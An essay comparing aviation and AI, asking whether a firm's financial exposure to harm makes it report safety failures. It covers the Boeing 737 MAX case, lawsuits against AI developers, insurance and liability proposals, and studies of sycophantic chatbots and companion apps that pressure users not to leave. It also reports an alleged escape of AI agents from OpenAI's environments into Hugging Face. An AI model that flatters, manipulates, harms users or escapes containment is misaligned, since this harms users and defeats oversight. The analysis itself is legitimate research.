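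How much their superiors knew is disputed. Boeing blamed two low-level employees. A jury later acquitted one of them, the only individual prosecutors charged. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed the company much more widely. It found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots, and had dismissed or inadequately addressed its own staff's concerns about MCAS. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

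In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Regulators then grounded the model for 20 months, until Boeing had made its flight-control software less powerful.

### What the crashes cost Boeing

Prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and agreed the same day to defer the prosecution if the company paid $2.5 billion. According to PubKGroup, about $1.77 billion of this was compensation for airlines that had bought the aircraft, $500 million was for the victims' families (about $1.4 million for each person killed), and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

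The case lasted another five years. In May 2024 the government decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. The two sides negotiated a guilty plea, but a judge rejected its terms that December. In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor, according to Fortune (2025).

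Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the families' challenge in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights, and that it had no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. Its decision took effect in June 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, so the case ended without a conviction.

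The two agreements total about $3.6 billion. That excludes the families' civil settlements and the sales and deliveries Boeing lost during the grounding, which almost certainly cost it far more. But airlines did come back, ordering about 750 MAX jets in 2021, 700 in 2022 and nearly 1,000 in 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

Most of these costs followed from the crashes and the grounding. The criminal penalty was for deceiving the FAA, so in principle it encouraged candour. But without the crashes, prosecutors might never have learned of the deception. A penalty imposed only after a crash adds little to the losses the crash would cause anyway.

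### Why such a large exposure did not lead to disclosure

The people who dealt with the FAA didn't stand to lose billions of dollars. If the two technical pilots hid the change from their managers, Boeing's potential losses never had a chance to influence the decision. If senior managers knew about the change, those potential losses didn't persuade them to disclose it. Boeing's account and the House report support different answers, and the acquittal makes it harder to choose between them. Either way, a firm's potential losses affect reporting only if they matter to the person deciding whether to report.

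Those people also faced deadlines. The House investigators wrote that "schedule pressure was visible to all Boeing employees" on the programme. Telling the FAA about MCAS could have led to simulator training, which would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt. That expense was more immediate and more certain than a crash.

Boeing also seems to have thought a crash very unlikely. Business Jet Traveler reports that the House investigators criticised Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond when MCAS activated wrongly. A company that expects pilots to correct a fault within seconds won't expect it to kill hundreds of people.

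Suppose, using invented figures, that a manufacturer would lose $20 billion from a pair of crashes, and that disclosure would cost it $100 million in training and delays. If it thinks disclosure would reduce the chance of those crashes by 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit is only $2 million. The benefit would exceed the cost only if the reduction were greater than 1 in 200. Even if the firm stood to lose ten times as much, the expected benefit would be only $20 million and its decision would not change, though a correct estimate of the danger might change it.

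A low estimate is a weaker excuse for the five months between the crashes. By then Boeing knew that an aircraft had crashed after MCAS activated, and pilots had learned that the system existed. According to Fortune (2024), the Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS but couldn't control the aircraft when a faulty sensor activated it. Telling pilots about the system was not enough to make the aircraft safe. A full account to the FAA in 2016 might have done more, if it had led someone to question the system's reliance on one sensor.

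The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a manufacturer with a great deal to lose from a crash can still fail to disclose a fault, but it doesn't show how often this happens. If another manufacturer disclosed a similar fault because it feared the cost of a crash, there was probably no crash or congressional inquiry, and few people outside the industry would have heard about it.

### Does financial exposure make airlines report?

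The studies of crash losses don't count safety reports. Studies of the link between airlines' finances and their safety have had mixed results. Alcaide and colleagues describe one that found no significant relation between US airlines' accident rates and financial records, and another that found a link with income but not with profitability. Even a clear link would only show that airlines with more to lose fly more safely, or that safer airlines make more money. Incident rates are also a poor guide, because they can rise when people report more, as controllers' recorded errors did after ATSAP began.

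The stock market may not push airlines towards safety at all. Scheraga and Ornstein argue in *Market forces and airline safety* that share prices move sharply after accidents because investors treat airline shares as short-term investments, and that these losses don't directly motivate better safety. Airlines also gain few customers by being safer. Savage notes that passengers can't easily compare the safety of mainstream airlines, and that boasting about safety might put people off flying altogether.

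The best argument that exposure encourages reporting is that one airline's crash can hurt the others. In the Taiwanese study, demand for rival airlines temporarily fell by 5%. Ho and colleagues found that rivals' share prices also fall after very deadly crashes. A large airline might therefore want to warn its competitors about a hazard that could kill hundreds of people, even after it has fixed its own aircraft. In the reporting rule, part of that airline's L_own depends on accidents that only a report can prevent.

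The incentive to share safety warnings weakens when passengers respond to a crash by switching airlines instead of staying at home. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found signs of both responses, with switching benefiting the crashed airline's direct competitors. Ho and colleagues found that rivals gain when a crash kills few people. *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety*, which covers US crashes from 1984 to 1997, found no switching between large airlines but fewer passengers for small ones. An airline acting only in its shareholders' interest would share warnings about the worst hazards but withhold many others.

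No study cited here tests whether airlines behave this way. A researcher could study an airline whose insurer starts making it bear more of each loss. If bearing losses encourages reporting, the airline should then pass on more warnings that help other airlines, not just have fewer accidents. The researcher would have to compare the airline with similar ones whose insurance had not changed, and check that the airline had not also changed how it treats staff who report. Otherwise, reports might have risen only because pilots had become less afraid of their managers.

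## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

A crash destroys the airline's aircraft and usually kills its crew, but when a chatbot gives fatal advice, the developer's staff and computers are unharmed. The developer loses money only if customers leave or somebody makes it pay, so its financial exposure depends heavily on courts, contracts and insurers.

### Following one loss

Suppose, with invented figures, that a small clinic puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a medicine, and she suffers $5 million of harm. She sues the clinic, whose insurer cites an AI exclusion and pays nothing. The clinic has $300,000 and turns to the developer for the rest, but software contracts often cap what a supplier owes at a year's fees, here $12,000. The patient gets at most $312,000 and bears about 94% of the loss herself.

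She might do better suing the developer directly, as the families in the cases below have done. Everyone else in the chain has some way of limiting the loss.

| Who | What they can lose | What may limit the loss |
|---|---|---|
| User | Life, health, money | Little except their own caution |
| Bystander | The same, without having chosen the product | Almost nothing |
| Business customer | Damages, data, reputation | Insurance, if it covers AI |
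| Developer | Damages, legal fees, customers | Contract caps, weak proof, bankruptcy |
| Insurer | Claims up to the policy's limit | Exclusions, higher premiums |
| Investor | The money invested | Selling early, owning shares in many firms |
| Engineer | Job, unvested shares | Pay already received, other job offers |

Bystanders are in the worst position because they had no chance to refuse the product. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In California, women are suing Elon Musk's AI company over sexual deepfakes of them that its chatbot, Grok, generated. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports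 that a federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, but that ruling doesn't settle whether the company owes the women anything.

### Lawsuits over deaths

The first prominent case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented personas. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She accused the platform of sexually and emotionally abusing him. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

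No jury heard that argument. In January 2026 Garcia settled with the company, its two founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy reported for CNN. Other developers learned that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but because the terms were not public, they didn't learn how much a death might cost them.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide in April 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that he misused the product. In early 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered this case coordinated with others so that one court could handle their shared questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*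 (2026) reports 13.

Not all of the coordinated ChatGPT product liability cases are about deaths, although MLex describes them that way. The plaintiffs' motion discussed eight cases, five of them wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Another coordinated case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. She was a bystander to his conversations with ChatGPT.

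More cases have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 complaints against the company on two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, four from private individuals, and one was a proposed class action over children's data. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a separate suit, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive.

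The states' suits may be easier to win than the families'. A family has to show that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is hard when a suicide may have several causes. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and a state can often punish a misleading claim without proving that it caused an injury.

### What the sums mean to large developers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with book authors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025). This is the clearest figure for what an AI developer has agreed to pay. By the following spring, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. At that rate the settlement equals about 12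 days of revenue, though Anthropic was much smaller when it agreed to pay.

US copyright law helps explain why copying books could cost so much. Courts can award damages within a fixed range for each work, and one class action can cover a huge number of works. When people die, each family sues separately and must prove what happened.

If a court awarded $10 million for one death, a firm with Anthropic's revenue would take in that much in under two hours. The prospect of one such lawsuit therefore gives a firm of this size little financial reason to disclose a fault, or even to repair it. Hundreds of such awards, punitive damages or an order to redesign a popular product would matter more, and bad publicity may too.

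### Character.AI runs out of money

A smaller developer can go bankrupt and still leave victims unpaid. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

Operating costs were probably the bigger problem. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the figures Koebler found in the chief executive's declaration. Revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, while computing cost about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, or $56.1 million in total. The company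 spent another $19.7 million on staff over the same period.

The company held an auction on 1 December. Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The larger bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court had scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

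The two bids total about $52 million, roughly a twentieth of the $1 billion at which investors valued the company in 2023. The company is also seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms would not normally inherit the old debts, so the app could continue under an owner that never had to pay for the harm it caused earlier. Anyone still owed money for an earlier injury would have to seek a share of the sale proceeds alongside the other creditors.

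Some people had already been paid. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Google put $2.7 billion into a deal with the company in 2024, and the founders returned to work at Google. They later had to settle with the families, and nobody outside the settlement knows who paid what. Still, an AI company's founders can make their money well before anyone sues, whereas an airline captain is on board when her aircraft crashes.

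This case is what one would expect from Shavell's work on firms too poor to pay. Character Technologies was also losing $8–9 million a month by August, so it had reason to doubt it would still exist when a new claim reached court.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related liabilities from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions often matter most to business customers, such as the clinic in the example, because they apply to the ordinary liability policies small firms buy.

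An insurance exclusion could make a large developer more careful, since it must pay for harm out of its own money. But if an uninsured firm is too small to pay, its victims go uncompensated. Exclusions therefore increase financial exposure mainly for firms that can afford to compensate victims.

Anthropic has warned prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning appears in the S-1 it filed in October 2026, the document in which a US company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the public. Airline crashes are much easier to insure. Insurers could estimate the losses from the Air India crash at Ahmedabad within weeks because they have priced many crashes, and a crash can destroy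 only a limited number of aircraft and lives. Nobody has comparable records for AI, and the same model runs in millions of places, so one flaw could produce a great many claims at once.

### What engineers stand to lose

Shares give an engineer some financial exposure to failures. They usually vest in stages, and an engineer who leaves early gives up the unvested ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an engineer holds $3 million in shares, half of them unvested. A serious incident that cut the share price by 10% would cost her $300,000. She would have far less at stake with only a salary, since her pay would be the same after an ordinary bad month.

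But the same shares make it riskier to speak out. If her report would reduce the chance of the incident by 1 in 1,000, it saves her an expected $300. If it also carries a 1 in 100 chance of her losing her job and $1.5 million in unvested shares, its expected cost is $15,000. Shares raise both L_own and C in the reporting rule, but here they add fifty times as much to the expected cost of reporting as to the expected saving. Whistleblower laws may lower that cost. Shares also give her no reason to report failures that wouldn't move the share price, which may well include the death of one user.

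In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose even their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo's decision shows that some engineers will risk a great deal to speak, but the agreements suggest that OpenAI did not expect most people to do so.

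An engineer who can sell shares before bad news becomes public has less reason to fear it. Such a sale could be insider trading. According to AskFuzz (2026), relaying a report in The Information, Anthropic has considered requiring ordinary employees to sell only through plans set up in advance. These plans would make it harder for employees to avoid losses from a problem they knew about, but each employee's exposure would still fall as the plan steadily sold their shares.

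Engineers can also leave. According to Bot Mutiny, many of Character Technologies' employees quit because they doubted that the company would last. An engineer who is unhappy about safety can also quit, and move to a job where nobody asks what she knows. Being able to find other work makes speaking out less frightening, but it also gives her an easier way to stop worrying.

### Where developers share the danger

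Developers are sometimes harmed by their own products, because their engineers use the models to write software. A model that deletes files or writes faulty code will often hurt them first, so one would expect developers to find and fix these faults fastest. These faults have little in common with the harms in the lawsuits, because an engineer testing a coding tool at work is in a very different position from a 14-year-old talking to an AI companion at night.

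A model can also damage the developer's own systems. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI, reached the internet and broke into another company's platform. This was the attack on Hugging Face that GovAI's brief discusses. The agents got through OpenAI's own barriers, so they might have done serious damage to OpenAI too.

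According to the complaint, OpenAI did not discover this until days afterwards. Shared danger can't prompt people to report something they don't know has happened. A pilot may not notice nearly hitting a mountain either, as United's crew did not until they looked at the chart again. But a pilot is at least present, whereas an AI developer may depend entirely on logs that somebody has to read.

A developer can also suffer from another developer's failure. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic tells investors a serious incident involving any advanced AI could harm its business, even if its own models were not to blame. Similarly, rival airlines' shares fall after very deadly crashes. This risk gives a developer the same reason to share a warning that an airline has.

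### Extinction risk and the shared aircraft

An advanced AI that killed everyone would kill the people who built it too. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The November complaint accuses developers of giving high odds to outcomes that include "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet". Anthropic itself warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

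On this view, developers face the same danger as everyone else, so they should want warnings to circulate for the same reason pilots do. At least one developer seems to have felt some personal danger. The complaint cites a 2016 profile in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said he prepared for survival partly because AI might attack people. Someone who makes such preparations expects a better chance of surviving than his neighbours, so he may not see his own risk as equal to theirs.

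The same complaint quotes him as saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime" there would be "great companies created". He may have been joking, but the remark describes a choice that airline pilots don't face, between large early rewards and a shared disaster that may come later or never.

The reporting rule shows how weak the selfish motive is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. That need not mean everyone dies, but suppose an engineer thinks it does and values her life at $10 million. Her expected loss from the danger is then $2.5 million. If reporting carries a 10% risk of losing $1 million in shares, its expected cost to her is $100,000, so a single report would have to remove 4% of the danger to be worth filing for her own sake. A report about one odd test result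 might remove a millionth of the danger, which would be worth $2.50 to her.

The result also depends on the odds of catastrophe, and people in the industry disagree widely about them. If the employee thinks the chance is 1%, a report that removed all of her own risk would be worth $100,000 to her, and one that removed only part of it would be worth less. People who think the odds are very high may refuse to work for a developer, which leaves decisions about reporting to those who are less worried.

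The result is very different if the engineer cares about other people. Eight billion lives at $10 million each are worth $80 quadrillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% and her report removes a millionth of that chance, the report is worth $20 billion to everyone else. She would have enough reason to file it even if she gave a stranger's life only 1/200,000 of the weight she gives her own. The prospect of extinction can therefore be an excellent reason to report, but for an engineer who cares about other people, the risk to her own life adds almost nothing to it.

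Competition weakens the comparison further. A pilot who turns back brings everyone on board back too, but an AI developer that stops leaves its rivals still building. Anthropic warns in its filing that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes, and its founders say they started the company largely to help avoid AI's dangers. People who believe this may see the shared danger as a reason to stay ahead of less careful firms, and could conclude that a report that slows their own company makes the world less safe.

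That reasoning is convenient for the people who use it, but it has some basis. Ding's model of safety warnings shows how a public warning can speed up a rival. The reasoning is much less persuasive against confidential reports of specific failures. A developer that explains how its agents escaped reveals little about how to build a more capable model and may prevent the same escape elsewhere.

Leaders who talk openly about extinction won't necessarily report incidents. A general warning applies to the whole industry and may even make a company's technology sound impressive, whereas a company that reports an incident admits that its own safeguards failed on a particular day.

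### Proposals to make developers pay more

If developers don't share enough of the danger, the law could make them bear more of its cost. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to find the careless decision inside a company whose records they can't see, but they would still have to prove that the product caused the harm.

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, objects that strict liability would discourage useful systems whose benefits courts can't see. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes him calling it "an epistemological arrogance". He has a point, because a court sees the person who followed bad medical advice but not the people who saw a doctor in time because a chatbot told them to. A developer that pays for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit may withdraw a product that prevents more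 deaths than it causes. But leaving victims to pay also distorts the developer's decision, because the developer then keeps the revenue even if the product does more harm than good. McGinnis's argument is stronger for medical advice than for a companion app with few comparable benefits.

Liability after the event can't deter a catastrophe so large that no firm could pay for it or no court would survive to hear the case. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe. These damages would be for the larger risk the developer took, and the developer would owe them even without malice or recklessness.

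Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $10 million, but no company could pay $10 trillion. Suppose the system also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a lesser accident that reveals the same danger. If a court would award $10 billion in punitive damages for the lesser accident, the developer's expected cost from those damages is also $10 million, and a very large firm could pay the $10 billion.

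The arithmetic works, but a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If it put that chance at 1 in 100,000, the right sum would be $100 billion instead of $10 billion. US courts also rarely let punitive damages exceed nine times the victim's compensation. If the lesser accident caused $1 million of harm, Weil's $10 billion would be 10,000 times that, so legislatures would probably have to change the law. Someone must also have suffered an injury that entitles them to sue, so the developer would owe nothing for a near miss.

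Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that they couldn't avoid paying claims by going bankrupt. Compulsory insurance would have helped anyone with an unpaid claim against Character Technologies. It might also create a form of reporting, because liability policies usually require customers to tell the insurer promptly about any incident that could lead to a claim. An insurer with many AI customers could then notice when several had the same problem. But this would work only if insurers used what they learned to prevent failures, not just to prepare for court. Anthropic's filing also suggests that insurers may be unable to cover the worst risks.

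The US nuclear industry deals with part of that problem through a shared pool. Each operator buys insurance for its own plant. If an accident costs more than that plant's insurance will pay, the other operators must contribute too. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor. Each operator can therefore lose money from accidents at other companies' plants, and it can help prevent those accidents only by sharing what it knows. A similar pool for AI would probably encourage more reporting than heavier liability on each developer alone. It would be harder to organise, because AI developers constantly compete for the same customers, which nuclear operators seldom do.

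### Liability for what a report reveals

All these proposals face the usual objection that heavier liability discourages candid reports, and recent lawsuits support it. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, according to Bernard and Hendrix, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Anthropic amended its S-1 on 10 November 2026, and that same week the four advocacy groups quoted its warning about insurance to argue against the company.

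But larger damages do not necessarily give a firm more reason to stay silent about a fault. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million injury, and the victim would have a 30% chance of winning in court. Silence then costs the firm $300,000 on average. Suppose also that reporting the fault would halve the chance of an injury but raise the victim's chance of winning to 60%, because the report would prove that the firm knew. Reporting then also costs $300,000 on average. If the damages triple, both figures rise to $900,000, so the two options still cost the same.

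In this example, the firm's incentive to report depends on how much the report helps the victim in court. If the law prevented her from using it, her chance of winning would stay at 30%, and reporting would cost the firm only $150,000. Heavier damages would then give the firm more reason to report. US law already has a similar rule for air crashes. A victim can't use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though she can still prove the same facts in other ways.

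Strict liability might also narrow the gap. An internal warning may decide the case when a victim has to prove carelessness, but under strict liability the developer pays regardless, so the warning matters mainly as evidence of what caused the harm. The punitive damages Weil proposes wouldn't depend on what the developer knew either. They would depend on how close the event came to catastrophe, and a frank incident report would be the best evidence of that.

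The calculation changes when someone has already been hurt, because a report can't undo the injury. For the firm, reporting only raises the victim's chance of winning from 30% to 60%, which costs $30 million on average. Higher damages then give the firm more reason to stay silent. Liability is therefore likely to suppress reports of actual harm more than reports of near misses, and a promise of confidentiality alone will not persuade many firms to report harm voluntarily. The law would need to compel them to report it or make concealing an injury cost them more than the injury itself.

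Securities law shows that a penalty for silence can produce disclosure. A company that hides important risks from investors may have to compensate them later. Anthropic devoted 93 of its S-1's 335 pages to risks, according to Ortutay. Chakravorti (2026) complains in the opinion article *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the public learns little from the filing about the risks to everyone else. That is roughly what one would expect, since it is investors who could sue over an omission.

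## AI products that earn more from harmful use

An airline earns nothing from a crash, but with some AI products, the behaviour that harms users can also bring them back the next day. In the reporting rule, the income from this repeat use is G, the money a firm loses if someone fixes the fault. A developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to remove a harmful behaviour, but if people use the product more because of it, the developer also has a reason to leave it alone.

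The best-studied example is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or works against the user's interests.

### How a harm can look like success

Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some scores come from users clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Before releasing a new version, developers often run an A/B test, in which they give the version to a small group of users and compare that group with everyone else. They measure which version people prefer and how often, how long and how intensively each group uses the product. If flattery raises ratings, training makes the chatbot more flattering. If flattery also brings users back more often, the A/B test favours the most flattering version, even if nobody at the company wanted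 a flattering chatbot.

In a hypothetical test, 100,000 people try a new version of a chatbot, and the share who return the next day rises from 50% to 51%. That is 1,000 extra people, which looks like a clear success. But the new version also pushes 1 user in 50,000, or two people in the test, into a serious mental health crisis. Nobody could distinguish those two crises from the ones that would have happened anyway. If the two people stay up all night talking to the chatbot, they raise the average time spent. Once 500 million people have the new version, the company gains 5 million daily visitors, and the new version has pushed 10,000 people into crisis.

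If each extra daily visitor is worth $10 a year, the update earns $50 million. If one in 100 of the people harmed wins $400,000 in court, damages come to $40 million, so the company still makes money. If two in 100 won, it would lose money. Managers who watched only the usage charts would think the year had gone well, even if a safety team that read the conversations had logged thousands of incidents.

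### Flattery that people prefer

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models on requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The tests included 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

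The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or criticised them. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in disputes in which Reddit readers had blamed them.

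These results show a preference for flattery more clearly than they show harm. In a preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people would choose to return to a chatbot like that. It may also have made some people apologise for things that weren't their fault, since nobody checked who was to blame in the real quarrels. Cheng and her colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and report that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement.

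Two of the same researchers helped run later experiments that did include one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral chatbot, a chatbot that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

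The harms were small. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. People felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than to the neutral one, but the researchers found no difference in general emotional well-being, time spent with others or willingness to admit they might be wrong. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than one with a neutral chatbot did. This suggests some of the effect Cheng's group measured came from the critical chatbot.

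But the preference for flattery remained. Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people talk briefly to all three chatbots, unlabelled, and choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer that relied on such choices would make its product more flattering without improving its advice.

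Real products may flatter users more than the one in this trial, which kept no memory between conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) tested models with two weeks of context from 38 users. Giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a stored profile of the user raised its rate of excessive agreement by 45%.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer an AI friend or partner and earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user and say goodbye after four exchanges, then recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps.

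On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies on average used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never used emotional pressure. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

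The contrast with Flourish fits the idea that commercial pressure produces this behaviour, but six apps are too few to settle it. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, yet among the five apps other than Flourish, PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates and Chai had the lowest. The audit also can't show that anyone designed the replies. A model trained on romantic fiction might plead with a departing user without being instructed to, and the company might then keep the behaviour because usage rose.

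To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or keep talking. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The two columns below come from different people, and the second group saw a slightly different neutral farewell.

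| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
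| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra time and messages. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. One wrote, "You can't stop me", which would appear in engagement data as another message from an active user.

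The hint kept people longest and did not make them more likely to say they would quit. A company that tested all five replies could therefore keep the hint and drop the replies that annoy people. But these results cover only the seconds people stayed after a single conversation and their guesses about an imaginary app. Nobody has shown whether the hint still works after people have seen it many times, or how much money it brings in.

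### Whether more use means more harm

More time with a chatbot isn't necessarily harmful. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the kind of chatbot use they assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

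Some trials have found benefits. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), one study found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube. In a six-week study, students who had a wellness companion ended up with better well-being than those without one. But another study found that texting a randomly chosen student every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot.

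Time spent is therefore a bad measure of both harm and benefit. A lonely person who feels better after an hour's conversation adds the same hour to the company's total as a deluded person who feels worse. Someone has to ask the users or read what they wrote to tell the two cases apart.

### The GPT-4o update

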